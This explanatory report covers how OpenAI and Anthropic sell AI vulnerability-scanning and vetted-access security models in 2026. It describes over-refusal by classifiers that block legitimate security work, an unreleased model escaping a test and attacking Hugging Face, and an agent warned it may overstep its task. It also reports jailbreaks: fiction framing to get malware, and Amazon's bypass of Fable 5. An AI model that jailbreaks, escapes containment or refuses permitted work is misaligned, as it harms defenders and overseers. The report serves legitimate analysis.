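# OpenAI and Anthropic in the cybersecurity market as hackers turn to AI

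## How hacking works and how AI entered the business of security

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computer systems and their data from people who have no right to access them. The industry is large and fairly old, because software has always contained mistakes and some of them let strangers in. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, entered the industry as sellers. Their language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and computer code) had become very good at finding such mistakes. Over the same months, criminals and government hackers used AI models for break-ins.

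An Economist article, which the Hindustan Times carried on 2 November as *Hackers are running riot with AI. Its makers want to cash in* (2026), described cybersecurity as a big opportunity for both OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, expects cybersecurity to become a "huge business" for the firm over the next two years. Anthropic named cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity in an October filing with the US securities regulator, according to EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026).

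Four days later, Sabin (2026) wrote about the threat from state-backed hackers in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, for the news site Axios. Sabin opened with three recent events: tampering with refrigerators at European grocery stores, a $6.3 billion theft of cryptocurrency, and an espionage campaign across 14 countries. There is good evidence of AI use only in the espionage campaign, where the security company CrowdStrike found that China-linked hackers had used an AI-powered tool called Artex. Sabin acknowledged that no clear evidence tied the refrigerator attacks to AI. The thieves who stole the cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance probably automated the movement of the money afterwards, but that need not involve a language model, and EconoTimes found nothing in the disclosures about the theft that linked it to AI.

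In Sabin's article, Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike who had tried Artex, compared what it did to the job of "a pen tester", or penetration tester. Penetration testers break into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A bank, for example, might hire a team to try to reach its payment system and report how they got there. The spies' tool did the same kind of work, but faster. This raises a question about Friar's forecast, because OpenAI and Anthropic propose to sell defenders a skill that attackers already use, and it is far from obvious which side gains more from it.

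### An intrusion, step by step

Analysts often break an attack into stages. *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, did this to assess whether generative AI could help hackers. Most intrusions roughly fit five stages: finding a target, finding a weakness, getting in, spreading, and stealing or damaging.

Some hackers choose a target for what it holds. Many others scan the internet for machines that run a particular program, regardless of who owns them. The hacker then looks for a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Examples include a customer database left open to the internet without a password and a mistake in a web shop's code that shows one customer another customer's orders.

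To get in through a vulnerability, a hacker needs an exploit, which is code or a sequence of steps that makes use of it. The exploit for the web shop might be changing an order number in the address bar, while one for a flaw deep in an operating system can be a program that takes an expert weeks to write. Because some exploits are so hard to develop, a long list of vulnerabilities does not necessarily mean an equally long list of possible break-ins.

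Many intruders don't need an exploit because they have a password. They buy one, trick an employee into revealing it, or take control of an employee's computer. Binance said an engineer's possibly compromised laptop may have enabled the withdrawals, EconoTimes reported.

The first computer an intruder breaks into is rarely the one they want, so they next spread through the network, for example from a receptionist's computer to an administrator's account and then to the servers. Security people call this lateral movement. The hacker then copies records, encrypts files and demands money for the key, or, as in the European grocery stores, raises the temperature until the food spoils.

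A case from 2025 involved nearly every step in this sequence. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026), a blog essay that draws on a report Anthropic published in August 2025, describes one person who attacked seventeen organisations over roughly three months with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The attacker had a stolen login for a VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to reach an office network from outside. The attacker then used Claude to collect more passwords, move through networks, pick out sensitive records and write ransom demands based on what each victim could pay. These steps were not new, but one person could now manage more of them.

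### The defender's work

Defenders start by searching their own software for flaws before anyone attacks it. They then triage the reported flaws, checking which are real and which are urgent. Of forty reports in a week, most may be false alarms and one may need a repair by the evening, and it takes a skilled person to tell them apart.

A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability, like the security updates that phones install overnight. The software's maker writes the patch. For open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, this is often done by a maintainer, who is responsible for the project and may be unpaid. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch, and a hospital or factory may put this off for months because updating means stopping a machine. Other staff watch the network for signs of an intruder (detection) and, when they find one, shut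 the intruder out, restore files from backups and work out how the break-in happened (recovery).

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic described a flaw that its model found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack. The flaw had been there for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It was a zero-day at the time, meaning a vulnerability that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Anthropic told the maintainers, and they patched it.

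From then on it was what *Who Pays?*, an analysis by CSIS, another Washington think tank, calls an "N-day", a vulnerability that people already know about. N-days remain dangerous because a patch shows any attentive hacker where the hole was, and every machine without the patch still has the hole.

Finding a flaw first helps, but defenders gain very little if they repair it late, and an attacker needs only one machine that nobody updated. The Star's *AI is on its way to upending cybersecurity* (2026) follows a popular view in describing the contest as a matter of who finds the flaws first, but the speed of repair matters too. If AI speeds up the finding but not triage and patching, defenders will have more known flaws waiting to be fixed.

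### What language models changed

Programs that search for software flaws without human help are older than chatbots. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines found and repaired flaws on their own. Language models came to hacking later, and at first had a smaller role, something like a tutor's. The Economist's *From ChatGPT to deepfakes* describes how Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security firm Cato Networks, got ChatGPT to write password-stealing software by setting the request in a story about a virtual world with no restrictions. The first code was faulty, and Simonovich had to go back and forth with the chatbot for up to six hours to fix it.

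An AI agent needs much less supervision. It is a language model run in a loop with tools to carry out many steps towards a goal. The model proposes a step, such as opening a file, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model then uses that result to propose the next step. An agent asked to repair a broken login page might read the code, run it, change a line and test the page again, with nobody watching. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI described a move from models that complete a few lines of code to models that work alone for hours or even days.

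Hacking suits this arrangement rather well because it consists largely of small attempts, most of which fail, and the target's response usually shows whether an attempt worked. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that by October 2026 hackers were turning into "AI agent babysitters". But Meyers told Sabin that the tools are "not magic" and still need weaknesses to exploit.

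The search for weaknesses is dual use, meaning that it serves both attack and defence. OpenAI gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may be a programmer planning to fix the code or someone looking for a way into a system that runs it. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, compares this with medicine, where nobody can teach doctors to treat poisonings without also teaching them how to poison. The essay concludes that making a model incapable of hacking while keeping it useful for security will not work.

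That seems right about knowledge, but it applies less to use, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can still check who is asking. This is the reasoning behind trusted access, in which an AI company vets users before giving them a model with fewer restrictions on security work. For example, a firm that tests banks' defences might qualify where an anonymous account would not.

But vetting works only while the company controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as those the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes, and run it outside its maker's control. The essay on Schneier on Security predicts that people will share such models without guardrails, as they once shared simple hacking tools. Having AI models report malicious requests to the authorities would, according to the essay, be useful for a few months at best.

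### What security companies sold before 2026

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security firms, built their businesses mainly on monitoring systems in use. CrowdStrike's main product is a small program that runs on a customer's laptops and servers, reports to CrowdStrike what other programs do, and blocks those that behave like an intruder's. The company also sells research on hacking groups and sends in specialists after a break-in. Palo Alto Networks started with firewalls, which inspect the traffic between a network and the internet and block any that breaks set rules. It later added monitoring for cloud computing and software that sorts alerts for a customer's security staff.

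Finding flaws was mostly a separate business. Companies such as Qualys and Tenable sold scanners that compare a customer's software with lists of known vulnerabilities, so they help against N-days but do little against zero-days. Programmers had tools that search code for risky patterns, and fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input until it crashes. Penetration testers and freelance bug-hunters supplied the judgement that these tools lacked, but they were expensive and scarce.

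A model that reads code belongs in this second group. Programmers use it in place of a pattern-matching tool, but its work is closer to a human tester's. In an example from Anthropic, FFmpeg, a widely used video program, had contained a flaw for 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Presumably the tests never ran the line under the conditions that trigger the flaw, but a reader who understands the code can work out those conditions instead of relying on chance.

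So the new products threaten vulnerability scanners and hired testers more directly than they do firewalls. They also do little about stolen passwords, the typical way in for attackers in 2025. That leaves plenty of work for the older security firms, whose relationship with the AI companies has so far been partly cooperative. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in the April project through which Anthropic gave selected organisations its most capable model. Customers appear to want both kinds of protection. Large companies have significantly raised their planned spending on AI models that detect vulnerabilities and on systems that monitor how their employees use AI, according to The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*.

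Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible bigger shift, in which AI routinely searches for flaws during software development and repairs them automatically before release. Part of the money that companies now spend on protecting software would then go to its developers, or to whoever sells them the AI model.

### From February to December 2026

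OpenAI was already testing a code-checking tool called Aardvark in private before the year began, as Axios reported. The main public events followed quickly.

- 5 February: OpenAI starts its pilot of trusted access.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release.
- 16 April: OpenAI names the first organisations in its scheme, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).
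- 23 June: Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now'*, reports a warning from the Five Eyes, an English-speaking intelligence alliance, that AI models specialised for cyberattacks are only months away.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that an unreleased model escaped a closed test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the incident behind The Economist's *Should AI labs … be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?*
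- 27 August: OpenAI, Anthropic and others, more than 100 signatories in all, warn of AI-driven attacks in an open letter, which CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) and The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) cover.
- 6 October: Anthropic opens a wider access programme for security professionals.
- 26 October: Anthropic makes its filing with the securities regulator.
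- 5 November: OpenAI introduces a specialised security model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, at first for a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports.
- 1 December: Faisal (2026), in *AI Labs Could Earn $50 Billion From Cyber Defense in 2027*, reports a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

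## What OpenAI and Anthropic sell to defenders

Both companies now sell a product that reads a customer's source code, reports security flaws and drafts fixes. Anthropic's product is Claude Security, and OpenAI's is Codex Security, which is part of a larger range called Daybreak. OpenAI also supplies models to established security firms, which build them into their own products.

The companies' manuals and price terms are the best evidence of what a customer gets for the money, but poor evidence of how well the products work. In its customer guide, *Use Claude Security*, Anthropic promises "fewer false positives" but gives no number or point of comparison. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* quotes satisfied customers, one of whom can go from scan to fixes "in a few clicks", but Anthropic chose whom to quote. A buyer would want to know what share of the reported flaws were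 real and how many real ones the scan missed. Still, companies are often franker in manuals than in announcements, because customers who run into a limitation will ask about it.

### How a scan-and-repair product works

Suppose a web shop buys Claude Security, and the shop's order page has the flaw described earlier, which lets a customer see someone else's order by changing the order number in the address bar.

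The shop first connects its repositories, the online folders that hold a program's code and its history of changes, with up to eight in a Claude Security project. The model reads the code and writes a threat model, a description of what the software does, who can reach it and what an attacker might want from it. It then runs a deep first scan, which takes from several minutes to hours. After that, Claude looks for changes to the code and scans them according to their risk, on no fixed schedule. Codex Security starts in much the same way. According to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*, it connects to repositories on the hosting service GitHub, builds a threat model and searches the repository's history for existing vulnerabilities.

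Customers can edit the threat model in both products, and they probably should. Anthropic concedes that Claude, working from the code, can miss how a company has set up its software. If the threat model wrongly describes the order page as open only to staff, Claude may rank the flaw too low or leave it out. Customers who read a false alarm can correct the threat model, but they get no such prompt when Claude leaves out a real flaw.

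Next, the model looks for ways to misuse the code. On the order page, each line may look normal. One line takes the order number from the address and another fetches that order from the database, but no line checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. A pattern-matching tool could easily miss that. Claude Security follows data from file to file, and Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, presents finding flaws that depend on context as the product's particular strength. OpenAI likewise relies on a language model's reasoning rather than on fuzzing or lists of known patterns.

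This flexibility makes the results less repeatable. Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that two scans of the same code can return different results. A scan that finds nothing is therefore fairly weak evidence that the code is secure, and a customer who wants more certainty has to pay for another scan.

The two products differ most in how they try to confirm a flaw. Claude Security has the model critically review its own findings in several stages before the customer sees them. Codex Security tries to reproduce the flaw in an isolated environment, where a test can do no harm. For the web shop, such a test might create two invented customers, log in as one and request the other's order. If the order appears, the flaw is almost certainly real. Anthropic's guide describes no such test, and a model that misinterprets the code may repeat the mistake on review.

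But a test needs a working copy of the software, which can be hard to set up for an old system with many parts. In its launch post, *Codex Security now in research preview*, OpenAI promises this kind of validation only "where possible". So OpenAI's method seems better in principle, though customers can't count on it for every finding.

Claude Security then gives each flaw one of four ratings. A Critical flaw lets anyone both read and change data over the network, without a login or a victim's help. A High flaw also has serious consequences, but the attacker needs a login or a victim's help, or can do only part of the damage. Medium and Low flaws do limited harm and are progressively harder to exploit.

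Anthropic illustrates the difference with SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database through an input field. Behind a login, the flaw rates High if the attacker can read and change data, and Medium if it exposes only a few harmless fields. The flaw in the shop's order page is behind a login and doesn't let anyone change data, but it would presumably rate High because it reveals names and addresses. Codex Security also ranks flaws by their likely effect on the customer's own system. Ranking flaws this way does part of the triage, provided the threat model is right.

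When a user clicks "Fix", Claude Code opens and drafts a patch. Scans run on a Claude Mythos model, from Anthropic's most capable family for security work, but Claude Code writes patches with whichever models the customer's account offers, so the patch may come from a weaker model than the one that found the flaw.

The patch for the order page might be a single line, but making sure that it closes the hole and breaks nothing else is harder. The shop's support staff still need to open every customer's order, and the page that prints invoices may have the same hole. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, Codex repeats the original attack, checks that legitimate uses still work, tries nearby ways around the patch and runs the project's own tests. Anthropic also offers a plugin that runs the scanner inside Claude Code, where a panel of AI agents checks each patch, according to its *Claude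 Security* listing.

Both companies leave the final decision on a patch to a person. Codex Security can turn its proposed patch into a pull request, a suggested change that colleagues review before it joins the main code, but it does not change the code by itself. Anthropic requires human review and approval of every patch.

The two companies differ on who closes a finding. Claude re-checks a finding when the relevant code changes and marks it fixed if the check succeeds. OpenAI's procedure keeps the finding open until a person has read the test results and closed it. Anthropic's method saves time, but a mistaken check could mark a real flaw as fixed. Claude also keeps a finding closed once an employee dismisses it as a false alarm, even if a later scan reports the same problem, so a hurried decision could hide a real flaw for months.

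### Who can buy the scanners, and at what price

Claude Security is in public beta for organisations on Claude's Enterprise plan, and each user needs a seat that includes Claude Code. Buyers do not need the vetting that Anthropic requires for less restricted use of its models. They receive the Mythos model's findings but cannot give it instructions, which is presumably why Anthropic is willing to sell the product so widely.

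OpenAI describes Codex Security as a research preview for subscribers to ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu, Business and Pro plans. Individuals can buy Pro, so a freelance programmer can use Codex Security. Freelancers can't use Anthropic's main scanner, but they can install the company's plugin, which is in beta for all Claude Code users and does not include the Mythos scans.

Both companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Anthropic adds no platform fee, but the customer must already have the Enterprise plan. The research firm Forrester saw a problem with this kind of pricing before OpenAI's terms were clear. It estimated in *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* that one thorough scan of a large company's repository could plausibly use millions of tokens. Weekly scans of everything such a company runs might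 cost much more than older security tools.

Forrester listed the price of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those rates, a scan that read ten million tokens and wrote one million would cost $375. A company that scanned 500 repositories of that size every week would pay nearly $10 million a year. Actual bills could be much lower, because after the first scan Claude Security often reads only what has changed, and it uses other models for simple jobs such as listing the files in a folder. But customers can't know the bill in advance, which may be a bigger problem than the price for a security department with a fixed annual budget.

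The companies have added some spending controls. Customers can set a separate spending limit for Claude Security and see its daily cost. OpenAI asks existing customers to opt in before paid use begins, and scanning pauses if the money runs out, which leaves new code unchecked. Anthropic was less cautious when it replaced the earlier version of Claude Security, which it retired on 23 November 2026. Projects with a scan schedule normally switched to continuous monitoring automatically within a day or two, at the customer's expense.

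To offset some of the cost, Anthropic gives eligible Enterprise customers up to $25,000 in credits in each of two months. The offer ends on 31 December 2026. The full credit for one month would pay for 66 scans at $375 each. The credits may also lead customers to underestimate what the product will cost them in January.

Some organisations will find the privacy terms harder to accept than the price. Claude Security does not support zero data retention, where an AI company keeps no copy of a customer's data, and it stops working if a customer manages its own encryption keys. Anthropic points customers who need zero data retention to the plugin. A bank with strict rules about its code has more to lose than most organisations, but may therefore be unable to use the strongest scanner.

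The findings need protection too, since an intruder could use a list of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic lets customers decide who can view, triage or manage them. But when a project's owner leaves the customer's company, the project passes to someone else, who can read its findings even for code they don't have permission to open on GitHub.

### Daybreak and the security firms

Daybreak is OpenAI's range of security products. It includes scanning tools and two levels of approved access to models: Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as code review, and Daybreak Red, for penetration testing and exploit research. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented two additions on 12 November. Daybreak Red Team automates penetration tests, and Daybreak Defense Factory speeds up patch preparation.

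OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* had already described the defense factory as "the glue between your existing tools". A company might have a Tenable scanner and a separate program for tracking its programmers' tasks. AI agents would connect the two, work out which reported flaws are real, and prepare and test repairs. Tenable could keep its customer under this plan, but OpenAI would take over much of the skilled work that follows a scan.

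OpenAI's names for these products are still unsettled. *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity*, an OpenAI sales page, describes Defense Factory as a service that runs on remote machines, but the description of its image still reads "Codex Security Cloud". OpenAI's help pages list Defense Factory as part of a plugin for Codex, its programming tool. Defense Factory is probably the new name for the cloud version of Codex Security, but a buyer should check which product the contract covers.

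An ordinary Daybreak customer may not resell access, build it into a product or use it on behalf of outside clients. Security firms that want to do any of these must join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which OpenAI started in June. At launch, partners could put a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions on security work into their products and services, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. OpenAI announced an expansion in August in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The named partners include consultancies such as Accenture, KPMG and PwC, and technology companies such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Cloudflare. OpenAI now calls the program the Daybreak Defense Network.

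OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* sets out two ways partners can use the models. They can build a model into a product, as CrowdStrike does in a tool that assesses risks in customers' cloud systems and advises on repairs. Or they can sell a service in which their own staff operate the model and the customer receives the result. Either way, the customer gets no direct access to the model. For example, a hospital that hires a consultancy for a penetration test would get a report on its weaknesses, but its staff could not ask the model to break into other systems.

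This makes OpenAI's job easier, because it can vet a limited number of specialist firms and leave them to deal with their customers. It also suits a customer who already pays CrowdStrike and doesn't want to learn another product, though the customer can't easily tell how much the AI model adds. Because so many competing firms use the same models, there is also some risk that several products that look independent will all overlook the same kind of flaw.

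OpenAI counted more than 35 partner products and services in September, but being on the partner list does not prove that a company has a finished one. Cisco is still "validating" the models in its scanners. On an earlier version of the partner page, OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, an Akamai executive was excited to evaluate how Akamai could "potentially" use the models. In *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Anthropic also offers Mythos through the products and services of "trusted partners", as well as through Claude Security.

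### Free and subsidised use

Many open-source maintainers look after software that large companies depend on, but have no budget for security. TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code* reported that when Anthropic introduced an early version of its scanner, it was working with some of these maintainers to refine it. The current product's terms, however, let customers scan only code that they or their company own, which excludes open-source projects unless they form part of the company's own codebase. The rule is reasonable, since scanning somebody else's program could reveal zero-days that the user might exploit. But it also stops well-meaning volunteers from checking projects that belong to others, and few unpaid maintainers will have an Enterprise plan anyway.

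The plugin is a more realistic option for them. Anthropic says the plugin can scan any repository the user can copy to their own machine. Anthropic's guide is not entirely clear on whether the ownership rule also applies to the plugin, so a maintainer would be wise to ask.

OpenAI founded Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits. The programme is meant to help widely used open-source projects repair flaws as well as find them. More than 30 projects had agreed to take part when ITPro covered the launch, including the programming language Python and cURL, a tool that transfers data over the internet.

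Maintainers can also apply for a share of the $1 billion that OpenAI promised to organisations with few resources for security in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September. The company aimed to have them use it within six months. It gives priority to American water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. A pilot with MS-ISAC, an organisation through which American state and local bodies share information about threats, combines access to the models with training. This combination could matter a great deal to a small water company, which may have no staff who can judge whether a reported flaw is real.

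OpenAI says in one passage that the $1 billion, which is not a cash grant, covers training, technical support and partnerships as well as access to its models. Its *Daybreak* page instead advertises "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". OpenAI sets the price of the access it gives away, so the programme will probably cost it considerably less than $1 billion. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither funding nor access.

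OpenAI made an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US federal government's purchasing agency. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) gives the terms, which run from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 and extend to state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves its usage charges. It will approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, also at half price. Agencies must apply separately for Daybreak Red and pay the standard rate.

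Anthropic's government version of Claude became generally available around the same time (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic wants to get Claude working across all Government arms*). It is broader than a code scanner, while OpenAI's agreement has specific terms for cyber defence.

The main offers at the start of December 2026 were:

| Route | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | Claude Security, in public beta for Enterprise customers; priced by the token | Codex Security, a research preview for Enterprise, Edu, Business and Pro subscribers; priced by the token |
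| Sale through security firms | Products and services from partners that use Mythos | Daybreak Defense Network; the partner keeps control of the model |
| Free or subsidised use | Up to $25,000 a month in launch credits for Enterprise customers, until 31 December | $1 billion commitment to defenders with few resources; Daybreak Blue at half price for US public bodies until the end of 2028 |

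## Who may use the models that are best at hacking

Security work often requires using an AI model directly rather than through a scanner. A hospital analyst who finds a suspicious program on a computer may want a model to reverse-engineer it, and a penetration tester may want a model to write an exploit. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve most of this work for users they have vetted, and they allow some of those users to do much more than others.

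On an ordinary paid account, the hospital could still have a model review code or repair known flaws, but it would soon run into refusals. Anthropic said in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work.

### How the models refuse

The companies train their models to decline dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that read what users ask and what the models produce, and stop the exchange if it looks like hacking.

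Classifiers make mistakes, and Anthropic sets its classifiers to block too much rather than too little, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a hospital programmer who asks why a login page accepts expired passwords might be blocked. Anthropic made the margin larger than ever for Claude Fable 5, a powerful model that it released to the public on 9 June 2026. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, it goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, conceded that this would affect some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

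Rerouting seems a sensible compromise because the programmer still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. But it keeps dangerous help from an attacker only where the weaker model is less capable. Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. When Anthropic then tested other models, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

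Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was harmless. But its result also means that the filter had been blocking help that an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming more often.

Removing the classifiers does little for a penetration tester if the model itself has learned to refuse. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its models carried out high-risk requests, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards in place and 2.0% without the classifiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote the test and chose requests that the general model was likely to refuse, so the 2.0% doesn't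 show how that model handles everyday defensive work.

### Anthropic moves from invitations to applications

In April Anthropic itself chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. It gave them access through Project Glasswing, which began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It did not yet have a formal application scheme for the model, and Axios reported that organisations spent two months privately lobbying for access.

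The group soon grew. In mid-April, Anthropic was about to give British banks access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that on 2 June the company added 150 organisations in 15 countries, from industries such as power and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios put the total at more than 200 companies and governments.

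Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a hospital would rarely affect nearly that many. A typical hospital would have benefited from Glasswing mainly through fixes that partners such as Microsoft made to software the hospital uses.

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, with a large safety margin, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those on its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that it was about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic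 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Over the summer, vetted users outside Glasswing could get fewer refusals from Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but could not use Mythos directly, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). On 6 October, Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, each of which included a Mythos model, so a hospital could now apply for direct access to a model that had been open only to chosen partners in the spring. Existing Glasswing members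 were to move to the highest tier.

### OpenAI's Cyber models

OpenAI started with a broader scheme than Anthropic. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, it added tiers with stricter checks to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had run since February. The highest tier gave users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much smaller group. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed Anthropic's gatekeeping as "fear-based marketing", according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Cyber Restrictions 2026*, but OpenAI then required users to apply for access to its own hacking tool.

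OpenAI published an example of how approval changed the responses of its next model, GPT-5.5. A user asked for a demonstration exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The default model might flag the chat as a security risk, or refuse and offer a program that checks whether a website has the flaw. For an approved user, the model built a vulnerable practice server and an exploit for it. A defender can use such a demonstration to check that a patch works, and an attacker could try to adapt it.

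By June OpenAI was also restricting its best security model, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. Only about 30 firms in its partner programme received it, CyberMaterial reported. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Approved users also complained about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still getting high refusal rates from the leading companies' models. That month OpenAI split its scheme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, with the new GPT-5.6-Cyber included in Red. That model's predecessor had completed only 57.3% of the high-risk requests in OpenAI's test.

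OpenAI delayed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI released Astra in September but did not give every user access to all of its security capabilities, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, on 5 November. It rated the model's hacking ability Critical under its own safety framework, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber's rating. OpenAI plans to give all Daybreak Red customers access, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

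### A hospital applies

Suppose a hospital with six security staff applies to both companies at the start of December 2026. It has business accounts with both and wants help analysing malicious software and investigating break-ins.

At Anthropic, the hospital needs Defense Access, the lowest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires one of the hospital's account administrators to submit a single application with its legal name, address and registration number, and a description of its security work. The hospital must confirm that staff log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. It must also replace its API keys, which let its own programs use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, the login must withstand phishing, where a fake website tricks someone into handing over a password or code, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed.

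Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. That is quick for an approval process but a long time during a ransomware attack, so it would be better for the hospital to apply before it needs the help. On an Enterprise plan, the hospital can then limit access to the six security staff. On the cheaper Team plan, everyone on the account gets access, including any staff outside the security team.

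The hospital gives up some privacy in return. Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described the scheme as a trade in which users accept closer monitoring and get fewer filters. Hospitals may find this harder to accept than most organisations do, because a file copied from an infected computer can contain patient records. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can keep it for internal work.

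At OpenAI, the team would start with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI may ask about the hospital's security capabilities and planned work, and it warns that buying its products does not guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator must enable the reduced refusals, and staff who use Codex must then switch them on.

In late November, Blue reduced refusals on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra or the newer GPT-6.2 models. So the hospital would have to choose between OpenAI's best general model with the usual refusals and an older one with fewer. Anthropic's Defense Access covers its newest Mythos model, although the filters may still block some permitted work.

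Now suppose the hospital wants to attack its own network as a test. Anthropic's Red Team Access would allow this, but a hospital with its own testers must show, among other things, that it has an established security programme and testers with suitable qualifications or experience. Six generalists would probably not qualify. Reviews are supposed to take two weeks but currently take longer. If the hospital hires outside testers, Anthropic wants their firm to apply instead, and the firm needs separate approval to work for clients.

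The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government, and an organization does not qualify just because it runs critical infrastructure.

OpenAI would require the hospital to get Daybreak Red, which involves stronger verification, and then a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Even with vetted staff, the AI agent could still misbehave. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and advises customers to keep them away from sensitive systems and the open internet. This advice is very important in a hospital, where an agent that goes beyond its task could interrupt treatment.

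| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
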